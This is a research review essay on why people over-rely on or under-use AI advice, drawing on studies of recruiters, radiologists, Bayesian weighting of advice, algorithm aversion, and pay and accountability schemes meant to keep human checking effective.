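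### How far the mazes support a choice

Most of these results would also make sense if people had stopped thinking. A bright line through a wall is easier to check, but it is also harder to miss, so someone who had never considered checking might notice it. A hard maze makes people less able to find the exit as well as less willing to look. Vasconcelos and colleagues write that people weigh costs and benefits "subconsciously", which makes their "strategic choice" fairly similar to the habit that Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender. The bonus study is the cleanest test because the size of the bonus did not change the maze or the advice, but a 50-cent bonus may still work partly by reminding people to pay attention.

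The group had also tried another task before mazes. In two earlier preregistered studies, people answered questions about Wikipedia passages of one paragraph or five, and some of them saw the AI's answer highlighted in the text. The researchers saw no large effect, stopped both studies early and did not report the figures. They argue that five paragraphs are too easy to skim, and many participants did describe skimming or searching. That may well be the reason, but the published support still comes from a task chosen after another had failed, and one in which errors are unusually easy to prove.

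### How a better AI could lead to worse decisions

The rule implies that people will check an AI less when it is more accurate. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua built a model in which this effect can be strong enough to make final decisions worse.

In the model, a recruiter decides whether to hire a candidate, who is either good or bad. An AI gives the candidate a score between 0 and 1. With a more precise AI, good candidates' scores cluster more closely near 1 and bad candidates' near 0. The recruiter uses the score to work out how likely the candidate is to be good. They can then either act on that probability without further effort or study the candidate, which takes effort *C* but guarantees a correct decision. If a right decision is worth 1, studying the candidate yields 1 − *C*. The recruiter therefore studies the candidate only when the probability lies between *C* and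 1 − *C*, where the score leaves enough doubt to justify the effort.

Suppose that half the candidates are good and that the effort costs 0.2. With a modest AI, a score of 0.7 might mean a 70% chance that the candidate is good. That is below 80%, so the recruiter studies the candidate and decides correctly. With a more precise AI, the same score might mean an 84% chance. The recruiter now hires without looking, and is wrong 16% of the time. Dell’Acqua's formulas give the following results across all candidates:

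| Accuracy of the AI alone | Candidates the recruiter studies | Accuracy of final decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 65% | 90% | 98.6% |
| 75% | 60% | 96.0% |
| 87.5% | 26% | 96.3% |
| 97% | 6% | 98.8% |

Accuracy falls as the AI improves from useless to moderately good, then rises again. The perfect score in the top row comes from the assumption that effort guarantees a right answer. Dell'Acqua made this assumption for simplicity and expects the tension to remain without it. It would probably remain but be weaker, because accuracy drops less when people stop trying if their effort wouldn't always have produced a right answer.

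The recruiter in the model is also never worse off with a better AI, because the effort saved is worth more to them than the accuracy lost. The employer loses only if the recruiter does nothing useful with the saved time. In *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, Qi and Wang (2026) study a worker who can spend the saved effort on further projects. If the worker judges the AI's ability correctly, total output rises as the AI improves, even though each project gets less attention. Output can fall only if the worker overrates the AI and reduces their effort too much.

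A more accurate AI can help people less than a less accurate one, even if nobody becomes careless. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) assumes that people discard an AI's recommendation when its confidence is low and do the task themselves. Extra accuracy on those cases then doesn't help them, and an AI that is less accurate overall may help more if it is right more often when it is confident.

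### The recruiters and the résumés

Dell'Acqua tested his model on 181 professional recruiters hired through a freelancing platform. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software job and chose whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from the records of people who had taken an international skills test, so he knew how good each applicant was at mathematics. The recruiters earned their usual hourly rate, plus up to $20 for accuracy.

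He assigned them at random to four groups of about 45. One group had no AI. The others had a "bad" AI that was right about 75% of the time, a "good" AI that was right about 85% of the time, or a nearly perfect one, and he told them how accurate it was. The first 12 résumés were practice with feedback, and the last 32 counted. The figures below for the groups with AI add its estimated effect to the average of the group without it:

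| | Followed the AI | Right decisions | Seconds per résumé |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% | 20.2 |
| "Bad" AI (75% accurate) | 53% | 75.4% | 30.2 |
| "Good" AI (85% accurate) | 74% | 74.4% | 18.8 |
| Nearly perfect AI (over 99%) | 85% | 84.8% | 18.8 |

In this experiment, recruiters with high-quality AI were right about two percentage points more often than those without AI, although chance could explain the difference. The popular summary is that better AI led to worse decisions. Ethan Mollick writes in his book *Co-Intelligence* that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI "or no AI at all" (quoted in Collins, 2024, *Human-AI collaboration*), but he is wrong about the comparison with no AI.

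The comparison with the bad AI has only weak support. The gap was one percentage point, and a gap at least that large would turn up about half the time if the two AIs had the same effect. Dell'Acqua also scored decisions on a 10-point scale that gave credit for being confident when right. On that scale, the bad AI's group did better by about 0.2 points, which is borderline statistically significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis). The HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a recent retelling from Dell'Acqua's institution, nevertheless calls the results "clear and striking".

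That retelling gives each AI's accuracy but doesn't compare it with the recruiters' results, a comparison that Collins regards as the main point. The good AI was right 85% of the time, and the recruiters who used it were more than 10 percentage points less accurate. The recruiters with the bad AI did no better than that AI alone. Collins concludes that people should leave simple prediction tasks like this one to the AI, and that the recruiters, if anything, relied on it too little.

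The published averages allow a rough estimate of what went wrong. For every 100 résumés, recruiters with the good AI corrected about 8 of its 15 errors but overruled about 18 of its 85 right recommendations. Under the fuller version of the rule, their scrutiny had negative value even before counting the effort. Recruiters with the bad AI overruled about 23 of its 75 right recommendations and corrected nearly all of its 25 errors. That correction rate is suspiciously high for people who were right only 72% of the time without help, and small inaccuracies in the averages could have inflated it. If it is roughly correct, though, these recruiters were more alert to errors than those with the good AI, as Dell'Acqua argues.

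The time recruiters spent is better evidence for his view. Those with the bad AI took about 11 seconds longer on each résumé than those with the good AI, a difference far larger than chance would produce, though they did not open reliably more sections. The extra time fits the rule, since checking is worth more when the AI errs more often.

The results for the groups with no AI and with the nearly perfect AI fit this view less well. In the model, any useful AI reduces effort, but in the experiment, recruiters with the good AI spent about as long on each résumé as those with no AI, while the bad AI made people slower. This seems to have happened more because the bad AI gave people extra work, perhaps in dealing with advice they doubted, than because the good AI made them inattentive. Recruiters who knew that their AI was right more than 99% of the time still spent 19 seconds on each résumé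 and overruled it in 15% of cases. They could have earned nearly the whole bonus by copying it, so people who checked only when the benefit outweighed the effort would not have behaved this way.

It is also unclear what the recruiters were responding to. Collins points out that the descriptions of the two AIs differed in wording as well as in percentages. The good AI was said to have performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while the bad one had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". He suspects that the wording mattered more than the numbers. He expects the difference in time to replicate but not the difference in accuracy. If he is right about the wording, an employer could keep people alert by describing a good AI more modestly, without giving them a worse one.

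### When people misjudge the bargain

One wall across the suggested path is enough to prove a maze solution wrong, but a résumé offers no such proof of how good someone is at mathematics. The same is true of many medical, legal and financial judgements, where a careful check may only produce a second opinion no better than the first. In such cases *q* is low and wrongful rejections are common, so checking may not be worthwhile however little effort it takes. Making advice easy to check is also hard in practice. In *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Vasconcelos acknowledges that developers have few kinds of explanation that take much less work to verify than doing the task itself.

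People may also be wrong about how much effort they are saving. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, asked 401 people to predict how long simple tasks would take, and had another 836 do the tasks, either alone or with a chatbot. Predictions for working alone were accurate on average, but those for working with the chatbot were almost a minute too low. People expected the chatbot to save over a minute per task, but it saved 26 seconds on the harder tasks and nothing measurable on the easy ones. On a logic problem, people with the chatbot took nearly two minutes longer than those without it, and the chatbot's answers tended to be long and hard to follow. People who said they disliked thinking expected to save the most time.

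The chatbot did make the work feel easier, by about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. Using it was therefore worthwhile for people who care mainly about mental effort, even when it saved no time, but those who care about time chose it because they misjudged the time involved. The study measured the time and effort of using an AI, not of checking its answers, so it doesn't show that people misjudge checking too. But a large part of checking is reading and understanding the answer, and people seem to forget to count that work.

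Misjudging the AI's accuracy can do more damage. In the earlier example, a person values the effort of a check at 3 cents, has 50 cents at stake, and uses an AI that is wrong 20% of the time. Checking is worth 9 cents. If they believe the AI is wrong only 5% of the time, they will think checking is worth 2.25 cents and stop, which is sensible given what they believe. Experience may not correct that belief. In Biswas's model, unchecked answers tend to look better than they are, and people learn the truth about an answer only when they verify it, so someone who stops checking also stops collecting evidence that the AI is less reliable than it seems.

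## The view that people misjudge what the advice is worth

People can read a recommendation carefully and still give it the wrong weight. On this view, they combine the advice badly with what they already know because they misjudge how reliable it is or how much of it is new to them, not because they stop thinking or skip checking it to save effort. To test this, researchers need a standard for how much advice should change someone's judgment, and they usually take one from probability theory.

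### The Bayesian benchmark

Bayes' rule gives the probability a person should assign to a claim after seeing new evidence, and it is easiest to use with odds. Suppose a patient is as likely as not to have pneumonia, so the odds are 1 to 1. A radiologist sees a shadow on the X-ray that is four times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. She multiplies the odds by four and gets 4 to 1, or an 80% chance of pneumonia.

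An AI then reads the same X-ray, and its output also favours pneumonia 4 to 1. If its evidence is independent of hers, she should multiply her odds by four again, which gives 16 to 1, or 94%. If the AI has only responded to the same shadow, its output adds no information and she should stay at 80%. Independence here means that knowing her reading would not help anyone predict the AI's, either among patients who have pneumonia or among those who don't. Two readers of one X-ray will rarely meet that condition.

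A person can therefore go wrong in the weight they give the AI, or in treating its evidence as independent when it overlaps with their own. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, put both errors into one model, which in terms of odds is

final odds = (own odds)^*d* × (AI's likelihood ratio)^*b*

The likelihood ratio, which is 4 in the example, is how many times more common the AI's output is among patients with the disease than among those without it. Someone who follows Bayes' rule has *b* = *d* = 1 and counts only what the AI adds to their own evidence. Agarwal and colleagues call it automation neglect when *b* is smaller than *d*, meaning the person underweights the AI, and automation bias when *b* is larger, a narrower use of the term than Mosier's. They call double counting signal dependence neglect.

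Double counting can push people in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, a radiologist puts one patient's chance at 40%, and the AI says 30%. On its own, the AI's estimate looks like evidence for the condition because it is well above 10%. If the radiologist treats it as independent of her own estimate, Bayes' rule raises hers from 40% to 72%. But if both estimates are based on the same shadow, which the AI rated as less worrying than she did, she has no reason to raise her estimate and may have reason to lower it.

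Someone who follows Bayes' rule with correct beliefs never does worse on average with more information, because they can always ignore it. So if AI advice makes people worse at a kind of case they could have recognised, they must be misusing it. Overweighting the advice or double counting can cause this, but underweighting alone can't, because a person who only underweights the advice still moves in the right direction, just not far enough.

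### An experiment with 227 radiologists

Agarwal and colleagues looked for these errors among 227 professional radiologists, most of whom they recruited through companies that read scans remotely for US healthcare providers. The study used X-rays from 324 past patients in Stanford's healthcare system. For each patient, the radiologists estimated the probability of various chest conditions and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad categories: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the middle of the chest.

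All the radiologists saw the X-ray. The researchers separately varied whether the radiologists also saw the AI's predictions and the patient's history, which made four combinations. The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier trained on 224,316 chest X-rays, and it gave a probability for each medical condition. The history consisted of the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which CheXpert had used. The history therefore gave radiologists information that was not in the X-ray, while the AI's predictions came from the same image they were looking at.

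Most of the radiologists (159) read 60 patients each, 15 in each of the four conditions. Another 33 read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones. The remaining 35 read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. The repeated readings showed how much the AI changed each radiologist's assessment of a given patient.

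Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers asked five experienced chest specialists to read every case and counted a condition as present if the average of their probability estimates was above 50%. Accuracy in this study therefore means agreement with the panel. The main results held under several other standards, including one that used only cases on which the panel was clear.

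CheXpert agreed with the panel more closely than 78% of the radiologists did. Statistically combining its predictions with the radiologists' own brought still closer agreement, so there was something to gain from using both. But seeing the AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average. Seeing the patient's history reduced the average gap between their stated probability and the panel's verdict by 4%, a small gain that shows they could use new information.

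They had taken the AI into account, since their estimates were about 18% closer to its predictions when they could see them. They also spent about 4% longer on each patient, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people stop thinking once they see an AI's answer, or that they use it to save effort. Few of them openly distrusted the AI, and only 16% said afterwards that they thought it was inaccurate.

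Average performance was flat, but radiologists did better when CheXpert predicted with high confidence that a condition was absent, and worse when its prediction was in the uncertain middle range. They could see how uncertain each prediction was, so their performance would not have fallen if they had applied Bayes' rule with correct beliefs.

### The measured weights

Agarwal and colleagues estimated the weights from the 68 radiologists who had read the same patients with and without the AI. They compared a model in which radiologists treat the AI's evidence as independent of their own with two in which they allow for overlap. The first model fitted much better, with a weight of 0.26 on the AI and 0.88 on the radiologist's own reading.

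With these weights, the radiologist in the pneumonia example would end up at 83%, which is 11 points too low if the AI's evidence is independent of hers and three points too high if it is the same evidence. In the second example, the AI's 30% would raise her estimate to about 50%, when it should have left it near 40% or lowered it. The actual radiologists made this kind of mistake when CheXpert's prediction lay between 20% and 60%. Seeing the prediction raised their estimates on average, whereas Bayes' rule would have lowered them.

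Overlapping evidence does not seem to explain the low weight of 0.26. In the two models that allow for overlap, a full weight would be correct, but the estimates were still only 0.25 and 0.53. The exact figure depends on the model, but in all three, radiologists gave the AI much less weight than their own reading.

The researchers also grouped readings by how double counting should affect the radiologist's assessment. In 22.5% of readings, it should move the assessment the wrong way, and the gap between the assessment and the panel's verdict grew by 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1. In 25.1%, it should move the assessment the right way without going too far, and the gap shrank by 0.095. In the remaining 52.4%, it should move the assessment the right way but possibly too far, and the gap grew by 0.032. Weighted by each group's share of readings, these changes almost cancel, which explains why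 the average gap barely changed.

This sorting probably overstates the pattern, because it uses the radiologist's own reading without the AI. After an unusually good or bad reading, the second would tend to be closer to average, with or without the AI. The losses in CheXpert's uncertain range don't have this problem, because the researchers sorted those cases by the AI's prediction. The model also predicts the direction of changes better than their size. It predicts an improvement of only 0.018 where the data show 0.095. The researchers did not preregister the model comparison.

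I would still be wary of concluding from the average weight that radiologists underweight AI, because the same people gave too little weight to the AI's confident predictions and were misled by its uncertain ones. They also differed a good deal from one another, and about 48% of them improved with the AI. Neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would improve, but Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 reanalysis by Daniel Martin in which radiologists who were better at judging their own accuracy gained more. We would expect this on the present account, since people need to know how good their own judgement is to weigh advice properly. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned well from false beliefs about the AI. They conclude that, unless someone can correct these errors, most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or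 to the AI alone.

### How often to follow, and when

Guo and colleagues distinguish between how often people follow an AI and how well they choose when to follow it. Correcting only how often people follow the AI can lower their scores.

Take 100 two-option cases in which a person and an AI disagree, so that exactly one of them is right. The AI is right in 60. Half the cases are of a kind that the person could learn to recognise, where the AI is right 90% of the time. In the other half it is right only 30% of the time. The person's score depends on how often they follow the AI and on how they choose the occasions:

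| Times the person follows the AI | How they choose the occasions | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | At random | 54 |
| 50 | At random | 50 |
| 100 | No choice to make | 60 |
| 70 | As well as possible | 72 |
| 50 | As well as possible | 80 |

The best possible score is 80, which comes from following the AI only on the 50 cases where it is strong. Someone who follows it 70 times at random is following it too often. But if a manager persuades them to cut back to the ideal 50 times, their score falls from 54 to 50, because they lose some of the AI's right answers without learning which cases it is strong on. While they can't tell the cases apart, they would do best to follow the AI every time. If they learn to recognise its strong cases and still follow it 70 times, they can score 72.

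Guo and colleagues express the two losses as shares of what collaboration could add. Write *R* for the best possible score, *R*ₘ for the best score at the person's actual rate of following, *B* for the score they actually get, and Δ for the gap between *R* and the better of the person or the AI alone. Then:

- reliance loss = (*R* − *R*ₘ) / Δ
- discrimination loss = (*R*ₘ − *B*) / Δ

In the example, Δ is 80 − 60 = 20. The reliance loss is (80 − 72)/20 = 0.4, and the discrimination loss, which results from poor discernment, is (72 − 54)/20 = 0.9. Their sum exceeds 1 because the person does worse than the AI alone.

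If people misjudge the AI's overall accuracy, Guo and colleagues suggest telling them how accurate it is on cases it has not seen before. If people know its accuracy but still follow it on the wrong cases, they may need a stronger reason to examine each case, or a display that helps them see where the AI tends to fail.

In practice, a remedy meant for one kind of loss can reduce the other instead. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Participants who saw the AI's overall accuracy did better than those who saw a heatmap of the words behind its verdict. The improvement came from discernment, and reliance loss was about the same in both groups, even though one would expect an accuracy figure to correct how often people follow the AI. Guo and colleagues suggest that the figure helped people work out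 when the AI was the better judge, but it's not obvious how, because the figure is the same for every review. They also point out that the experiment was a poor place to look for gains from teamwork, because the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would hardly have improved on it.

Their third reanalysis was of a study by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, in which people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Participants who had the AI's help did better than unaided people when they gave a probability, but only about as well when they gave a yes or no. Some of them may have combined the evidence tolerably well but lost information at another point, when they turned their estimate into a decision.

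Discrimination losses look larger than they are when every case is different, as with hotel reviews or legal puzzles. The ideal decision-maker is calculated from the experiment's own data, so it can in effect look up which side was right each time, which no real person could do. Guo and colleagues repeated the calculation with similar cases grouped together, which removes much of this advantage, and reached the same conclusions.

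Telling the radiologists to trust the AI more would raise the weight they give it above 0.26, which would help when its evidence is new to them. But the radiologist who wrongly moved from 40% to 50% would move to 72% if they gave the AI full weight.

### Algorithm aversion

In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described the opposite of overreliance, which they called algorithm aversion. In their experiments, people chose whether to tie their pay to an algorithm's forecasts or a human's. Those who had watched the algorithm make forecasts, including mistakes, were less willing to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat the human. The term now covers any tendency to reject advice from an algorithm that one would accept from a person.

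Algorithm aversion, as first described, is a misjudgement of evidence. Suppose someone thinks an algorithm errs either 10% or 20% of the time, and considers the two rates equally likely, so they expect an error rate of 15%. After they see one error, that expectation should rise to about 17% by Bayes' rule. If the human alternative errs 30% of the time, the algorithm is still much better, and a person who drops it has given one error far too much weight.

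Later work has made aversion look less like a general trait. Logg and colleagues found the reverse, and a meta-analysis summarised by the American Marketing Association found that the preference for human advice fades when people evaluate advice without having to act on it. For example, people are more likely to adopt a health plan from a human adviser, but they rate an AI's plan just as highly when they don't have to follow it. This difference can't fully explain the conflicting results, because Logg's participants used the advice in their own estimates.

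Most of the evidence for either tendency also comes from single decisions, as *Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions* points out, but people increasingly consult the same system repeatedly. In the first of its five experiments, people with experience of a task gave advice on it, and they favoured the option that was better most of the time even when it was worse on average. For example, gaining €1 nine times in ten and losing €20 the tenth time is usually better than getting nothing, but worse on average. If people judge advisers in the same way, repeated use would teach them to overrate an AI that is usually right but occasionally disastrous, which is the opposite of the problem Dietvorst's participants had.

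Agarwal and colleagues say that their radiologists' neglect of the AI resembles algorithm aversion. It does, but their experiment can't show aversion in the wider sense because it never offered the radiologists a second opinion from a human colleague. They might have given a colleague's opinion the same weight, 0.26, that they gave the AI's. People often give other people's information less weight than their own, a possibility that Agarwal and colleagues also raise. To separate a dislike of algorithms from a general reluctance to take advice, researchers have to give people similar advice, labelled as coming from either an algorithm or a person, and compare how they use it.

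### Attitudes and what people do

*AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso, 2023) used an investment game played for real incentives. In each round, participants chose an amount to invest, received advice from an AI or a human, and then chose a final amount. The first experiment had 138 participants, who played 32 rounds, and the second had 578, who played 26.

When asked beforehand, people in the first experiment slightly preferred human advisers, averaging about 57 on a scale where 50 meant indifference and 100 meant a strong preference for a human. But they moved their investments an average of 43% of the way towards the advice, with no difference between AI and human advisers, and the second experiment gave the same result. Only people who strongly favoured one kind of adviser took more of its advice. People's stated intentions for using the advice predicted their behaviour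 better than their preference for an adviser did.

So a person can prefer human advisers and still use an AI's advice just as much. In *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, Himmelstein and Budescu (2023) similarly found that preferring one source of forecasts did not predict whether or how people used its advice. Surveys that ask people whether they would rather hear from a human or an AI are therefore a poor guide to overreliance. But Musso's 43% doesn't show whether people took too much advice or too little. If the adviser and investor were equally good and their errors independent, the investor would do best to move about halfway toward the advice, but if the adviser was much better, 43% was too little.

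In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) tested whether people who think well of AI use it worse. They had 295 people judge whether 80 faces were real or synthetic. Each face came with guidance. Some participants were told it came from an AI, and others that it came from humans. The researchers had made it up, and it was right exactly half the time, no better than a coin toss.

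People with AI guidance agreed with it on 30.5 of the 40 faces where it was right and on 17.9 of the 40 where it was wrong, a measured overreliance of 45%. With human guidance the figures were 30.2 and 16.7, and the overall difference between the two sources could be due to chance. Pearson and colleagues conclude that people used the guidance strategically, relying on it more when it was useful, but their figures don't support this. People in an earlier study, who had no guidance, were right about 67% of the time. At that accuracy, people who ignored the guidance would still have agreed with it 67% of the time when it was right and 33% of the time when it was wrong, a gap of 34 percentage points. With AI guidance the gap was about 32 points. People agreed with the guidance more often than if they had ignored it, whether it was right or wrong, which suggests that it swayed them without their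 being able to tell when it was good. Those who said they always used it were also less accurate than those who used it sometimes or not at all.

Pearson and colleagues found that, among people given AI guidance, those with more positive attitudes towards AI were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones. Trust in other people made no such difference among those given human guidance. The guidance was worthless, so anyone who gave it more weight because they liked AI would have done worse, which fits the view that people misjudge what advice is worth.

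The paper's further suggestion that AI guidance may be "uniquely placed" to bias people is too strong. People followed the two kinds of guidance about equally often, and a link that appears in one group but not the other doesn't establish that the groups differ. The two questionnaires also measured different things. One asked what people thought of AI in general, and the other asked whether they found people honest and trustworthy. Participants filled in both after the task, so the task may have affected their answers.

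## The view that pay rules and accountability shape reliance

Some researchers attribute poor reliance to the organisation rather than the person. In their view, people follow an AI about as often as their pay, targets, reviewers and legal exposure make it sensible for them to do so, which may be more or less often than is good for the decision. A wrong label might cost a company $100, but a worker who earns 5 cents for each right label has only 5 cents at stake. That worker may think clearly, judge the AI correctly and still skip a check the company would want.

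In *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model this gap between the results institutions reward and the effort workers bear. They find that workers with almost the same ability to verify an AI's output can behave very differently. Checking may be barely worthwhile for one worker but not for a colleague who catches slightly fewer errors, so the colleague stops checking.

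### Why paying for right answers works less well as AI improves

Suppose a company pays an amount *R* for each correct answer. As in the rule for when checking pays, *a* is the AI's accuracy and *q* is the chance that the worker corrects an error. If a little more effort raises *q* by Δ*q* and costs the worker Δ*c*, it earns them an extra *R* × (1 − *a*) × Δ*q* on average, because it helps only when the AI is wrong. To make the effort worthwhile, the company has to pay at least

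*R* = (Δ*c* / Δ*q*) / (1 − *a*)

If it costs a worker a tenth of a cent in effort to raise the chance of catching an error by 10 percentage points, the ratio Δ*c*/Δ*q* is 1 cent. The payment then depends only on the AI's accuracy:

| AI's accuracy | Payment per correct answer | Approximate pay for 1,000 answers | AI errors in 1,000 answers | Pay per AI error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 cents | $50 | 200 | $0.25 |
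| 95% | 20 cents | $200 | 50 | $4 |
| 99% | $1 | $1,000 | 10 | $100 |
| 99.9% | $10 | $10,000 | 1 | $10,000 |

The pay per error rises faster than the pay per answer because the company pays more for each answer and has fewer errors to catch. At 99.9% accuracy, nearly all the money goes to answers the AI would have got right anyway.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School described this problem in 2025 and called it the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, they conclude that vigilance can become so expensive that a rational company may delay adopting a better AI, let it run without oversight and accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people alert. The company may do this even when a vigilant person working with the better AI would produce the best results.

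They also suggest using AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. If an AI is 99% accurate overall and all its errors fall within a recognisable 5% of tasks, it is only 80% accurate on those tasks. By the formula, a payment of 5 cents per answer is then enough to keep people checking them. The company would pay about $2.50 for the 50 difficult answers instead of $1,000 for all 1,000. This saving depends on workers recognising the difficult tasks, which the radiologists and law-test participants in earlier experiments were not good at.

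The formula also treats money as the worker's only motive, so it can't explain why Dell'Acqua's recruiters kept reading résumés even when their AI was nearly perfect.

### Incentive collapse and planted errors

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that the expected payment needed to sustain a given level of effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. They call this incentive collapse. The result holds for any payment that depends only on which answers turn out to be correct and never falls when more of them are. A company therefore cannot avoid the problem entirely by offering a large prize for a perfect batch, or by basing bonuses on random spot checks, team comparisons or overall accuracy.

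The general result is weaker than the one for a fixed payment per correct answer. With a fixed payment, the cost grows in proportion to 1/(1 − *a*), so it is 200 times as high at 99.9% accuracy as at 80%. For all other rules, Yin and colleagues prove only that, if the worker values every extra dollar equally, the cost grows at least as fast as the logarithm of 1/(1 − *a*), which is only about four times as high at 99.9% as at 80%. The true cost may be much higher than this minimum, but the proof does not rule out a well-designed prize that keeps people checking quite cheaply at any accuracy an AI is likely to reach.

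Both results also assume that a company can't take money from its workers. Fining workers $10 for each wrong answer would give them the same reason to check as paying them $10 for each right one. But at 99.9% accuracy, a worker who never checked would lose only about a cent per answer on average, so the company could offset the fines with slightly higher base pay. Few employers can fine people, but the threat of dismissal or a lawsuit has a similar effect.

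Yin and colleagues propose planting errors instead. The company picks a small, random share of tasks for which it already knows the answer, makes the AI answer them incorrectly, and pays a bonus to workers who correct the errors. The worker's effort always matters on these tasks because the AI is always wrong. Ordinary spot checks don't solve the problem, because the AI is right on almost all the tasks that the company checks.

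With the same 1-cent ratio as before, a company that plants errors in 5% of tasks, only where they can do no harm, needs to offer a bonus of 20 cents. The bonuses cost at most 1 cent per task on average, or $10 for 1,000 tasks, whether the AI is 80% or 99.9% accurate.

This works only if workers can't spot the planted tasks without checking the answer. Yin and colleagues suggest altering the AI's output slightly or reusing real mistakes that people have already corrected. They estimate that their full method, which also chooses which items to send to people, would cut the budget needed for a given level of statistical precision by about 80% on survey data and 70% on protein data. The data sets were real, but the workers were simulated, with effort that followed the model's equations, so the estimates can't show how actual people would respond to an employer that feeds them false answers.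 Planting errors would also be harder in a hospital than in a labelling company, because someone would have to intercept every planted error that a doctor missed.

### Paying people to decide for themselves

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, tried a different kind of bonus on real people. In their model, a person either accepts the AI's answer or solves the task alone. A correct answer earns γ, a wrong one costs β, and solving the task takes effort worth λ. The person is right with probability *P*_H when working alone, and the AI is right with probability *P*_AI. Accepting is the better choice for the person when

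*P*_AI ≥ *P*_H − λ / (γ + β)

Suppose a correct answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one costs nothing, and the effort of working out the answer alone is worth 0.6 pence. The effort is then worth as much as a gain of 10 percentage points in accuracy, so someone who would be right 80% of the time alone should accept the answers of any AI that is right at least 70% of the time. If the AI is right less than 80% of the time, they know it is worse than they are, but the extra accuracy isn't worth the effort. Holstein and colleagues call this overreliance and attribute it to the pay rule.

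Their remedy is a bonus θ for people who choose to solve the task themselves and get it right. If θ equals λ/*P*_H, or 0.75 pence in this example, it exactly offsets the effort, so people do best by relying on whichever is more likely to be right, themselves or the AI.

To test this, they had 180 Americans identify the objects in 30 distorted images, choosing from 16 categories, within five minutes. People did better than the AI on ten of the images, the AI did better on another ten, and the two did about equally well on the rest. Participants saw the AI's answer and a rough confidence level, then chose either to accept it or to solve the image themselves. Holstein and colleagues assigned 60 people to each of three pay schemes, all with a maximum of £1.80:

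- Ordinary pay was 6p for each correct answer.
- The flat bonus scheme paid 3p for each correct answer, plus 3p if the person had chosen to solve the image.
- The targeted bonus scheme also paid 3p for each correct answer, plus 6p for solving the image, but only when the AI's confidence was low.

| | Ordinary pay | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose to accept the AI's answer | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
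| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Accuracy on all images | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people had the advantage | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Accuracy where the AI had the advantage | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| Images completed, out of 30 | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses made people much less likely to accept the AI's answer openly. But many participants, especially those with the flat bonus, chose to solve the image themselves and then entered the answer the AI had just shown them. Some admitted they did this for the money even when they agreed with the AI. Others presumably reached the same answer by working it out themselves, and the figures don't separate the two groups.

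Adding the first two rows gives a rough idea of how often people's final answers matched the AI's. The total fell by about 9 points with the flat bonus and 16 with the targeted one, or by about 7 and 14 if the second row counts only images that people chose to solve. Open acceptance fell much more, by 37 and 31 points. Much of the change was therefore in which button people pressed, and the bonus paid them directly for that choice.

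The gains in accuracy are also less certain than Holstein and colleagues suggest. They report that the targeted bonus raised overall accuracy and that chance could hardly explain the rise, but it was only one percentage point, or 0.09 standard deviations. With 60 people in each group, an ordinary comparison would need a difference of about 0.36 standard deviations to rule out chance at the usual level. Even the rise of about 7 points on images where people had the advantage was only 0.25 standard deviations. Their analysis gives more weight to participants who completed more images, and this weighting probably made the sample look larger than it was.

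Targeting still looks sensible, because people with the targeted bonus accepted the AI's answer on 10% of the images that carried a bonus and 45% of those that didn't. But they also reported a higher mental workload and completed fewer images. An employer would have to weigh these drawbacks, and the difficulty of measuring how confident the AI should be and how much effort each task takes, against any gain in accuracy.

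### Having to explain a decision

An organisation can give people a stake in a decision through pay or by making them accountable, which in this research usually means that they expect to have to explain or justify what they did. In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested accountability with students in a simulated flight task. Students who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias than the others.

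Mosier and colleagues also varied accountability in flight simulations with professional pilots, but found no significant effect on the pilots' performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. However, the researchers found this only when they looked through the data afterwards, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Pilots may have responded differently because they already expect to answer for their mistakes, so an experimenter's instructions add little.

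More recent results are mixed too. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students tried to identify targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but only if they weren't held accountable. By contrast, BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a hiring experiment in which reminding people that they were responsible for the final decision didn't help. The two results may be compatible, because a reminder of responsibility is weaker than having to defend a decision in an interview.

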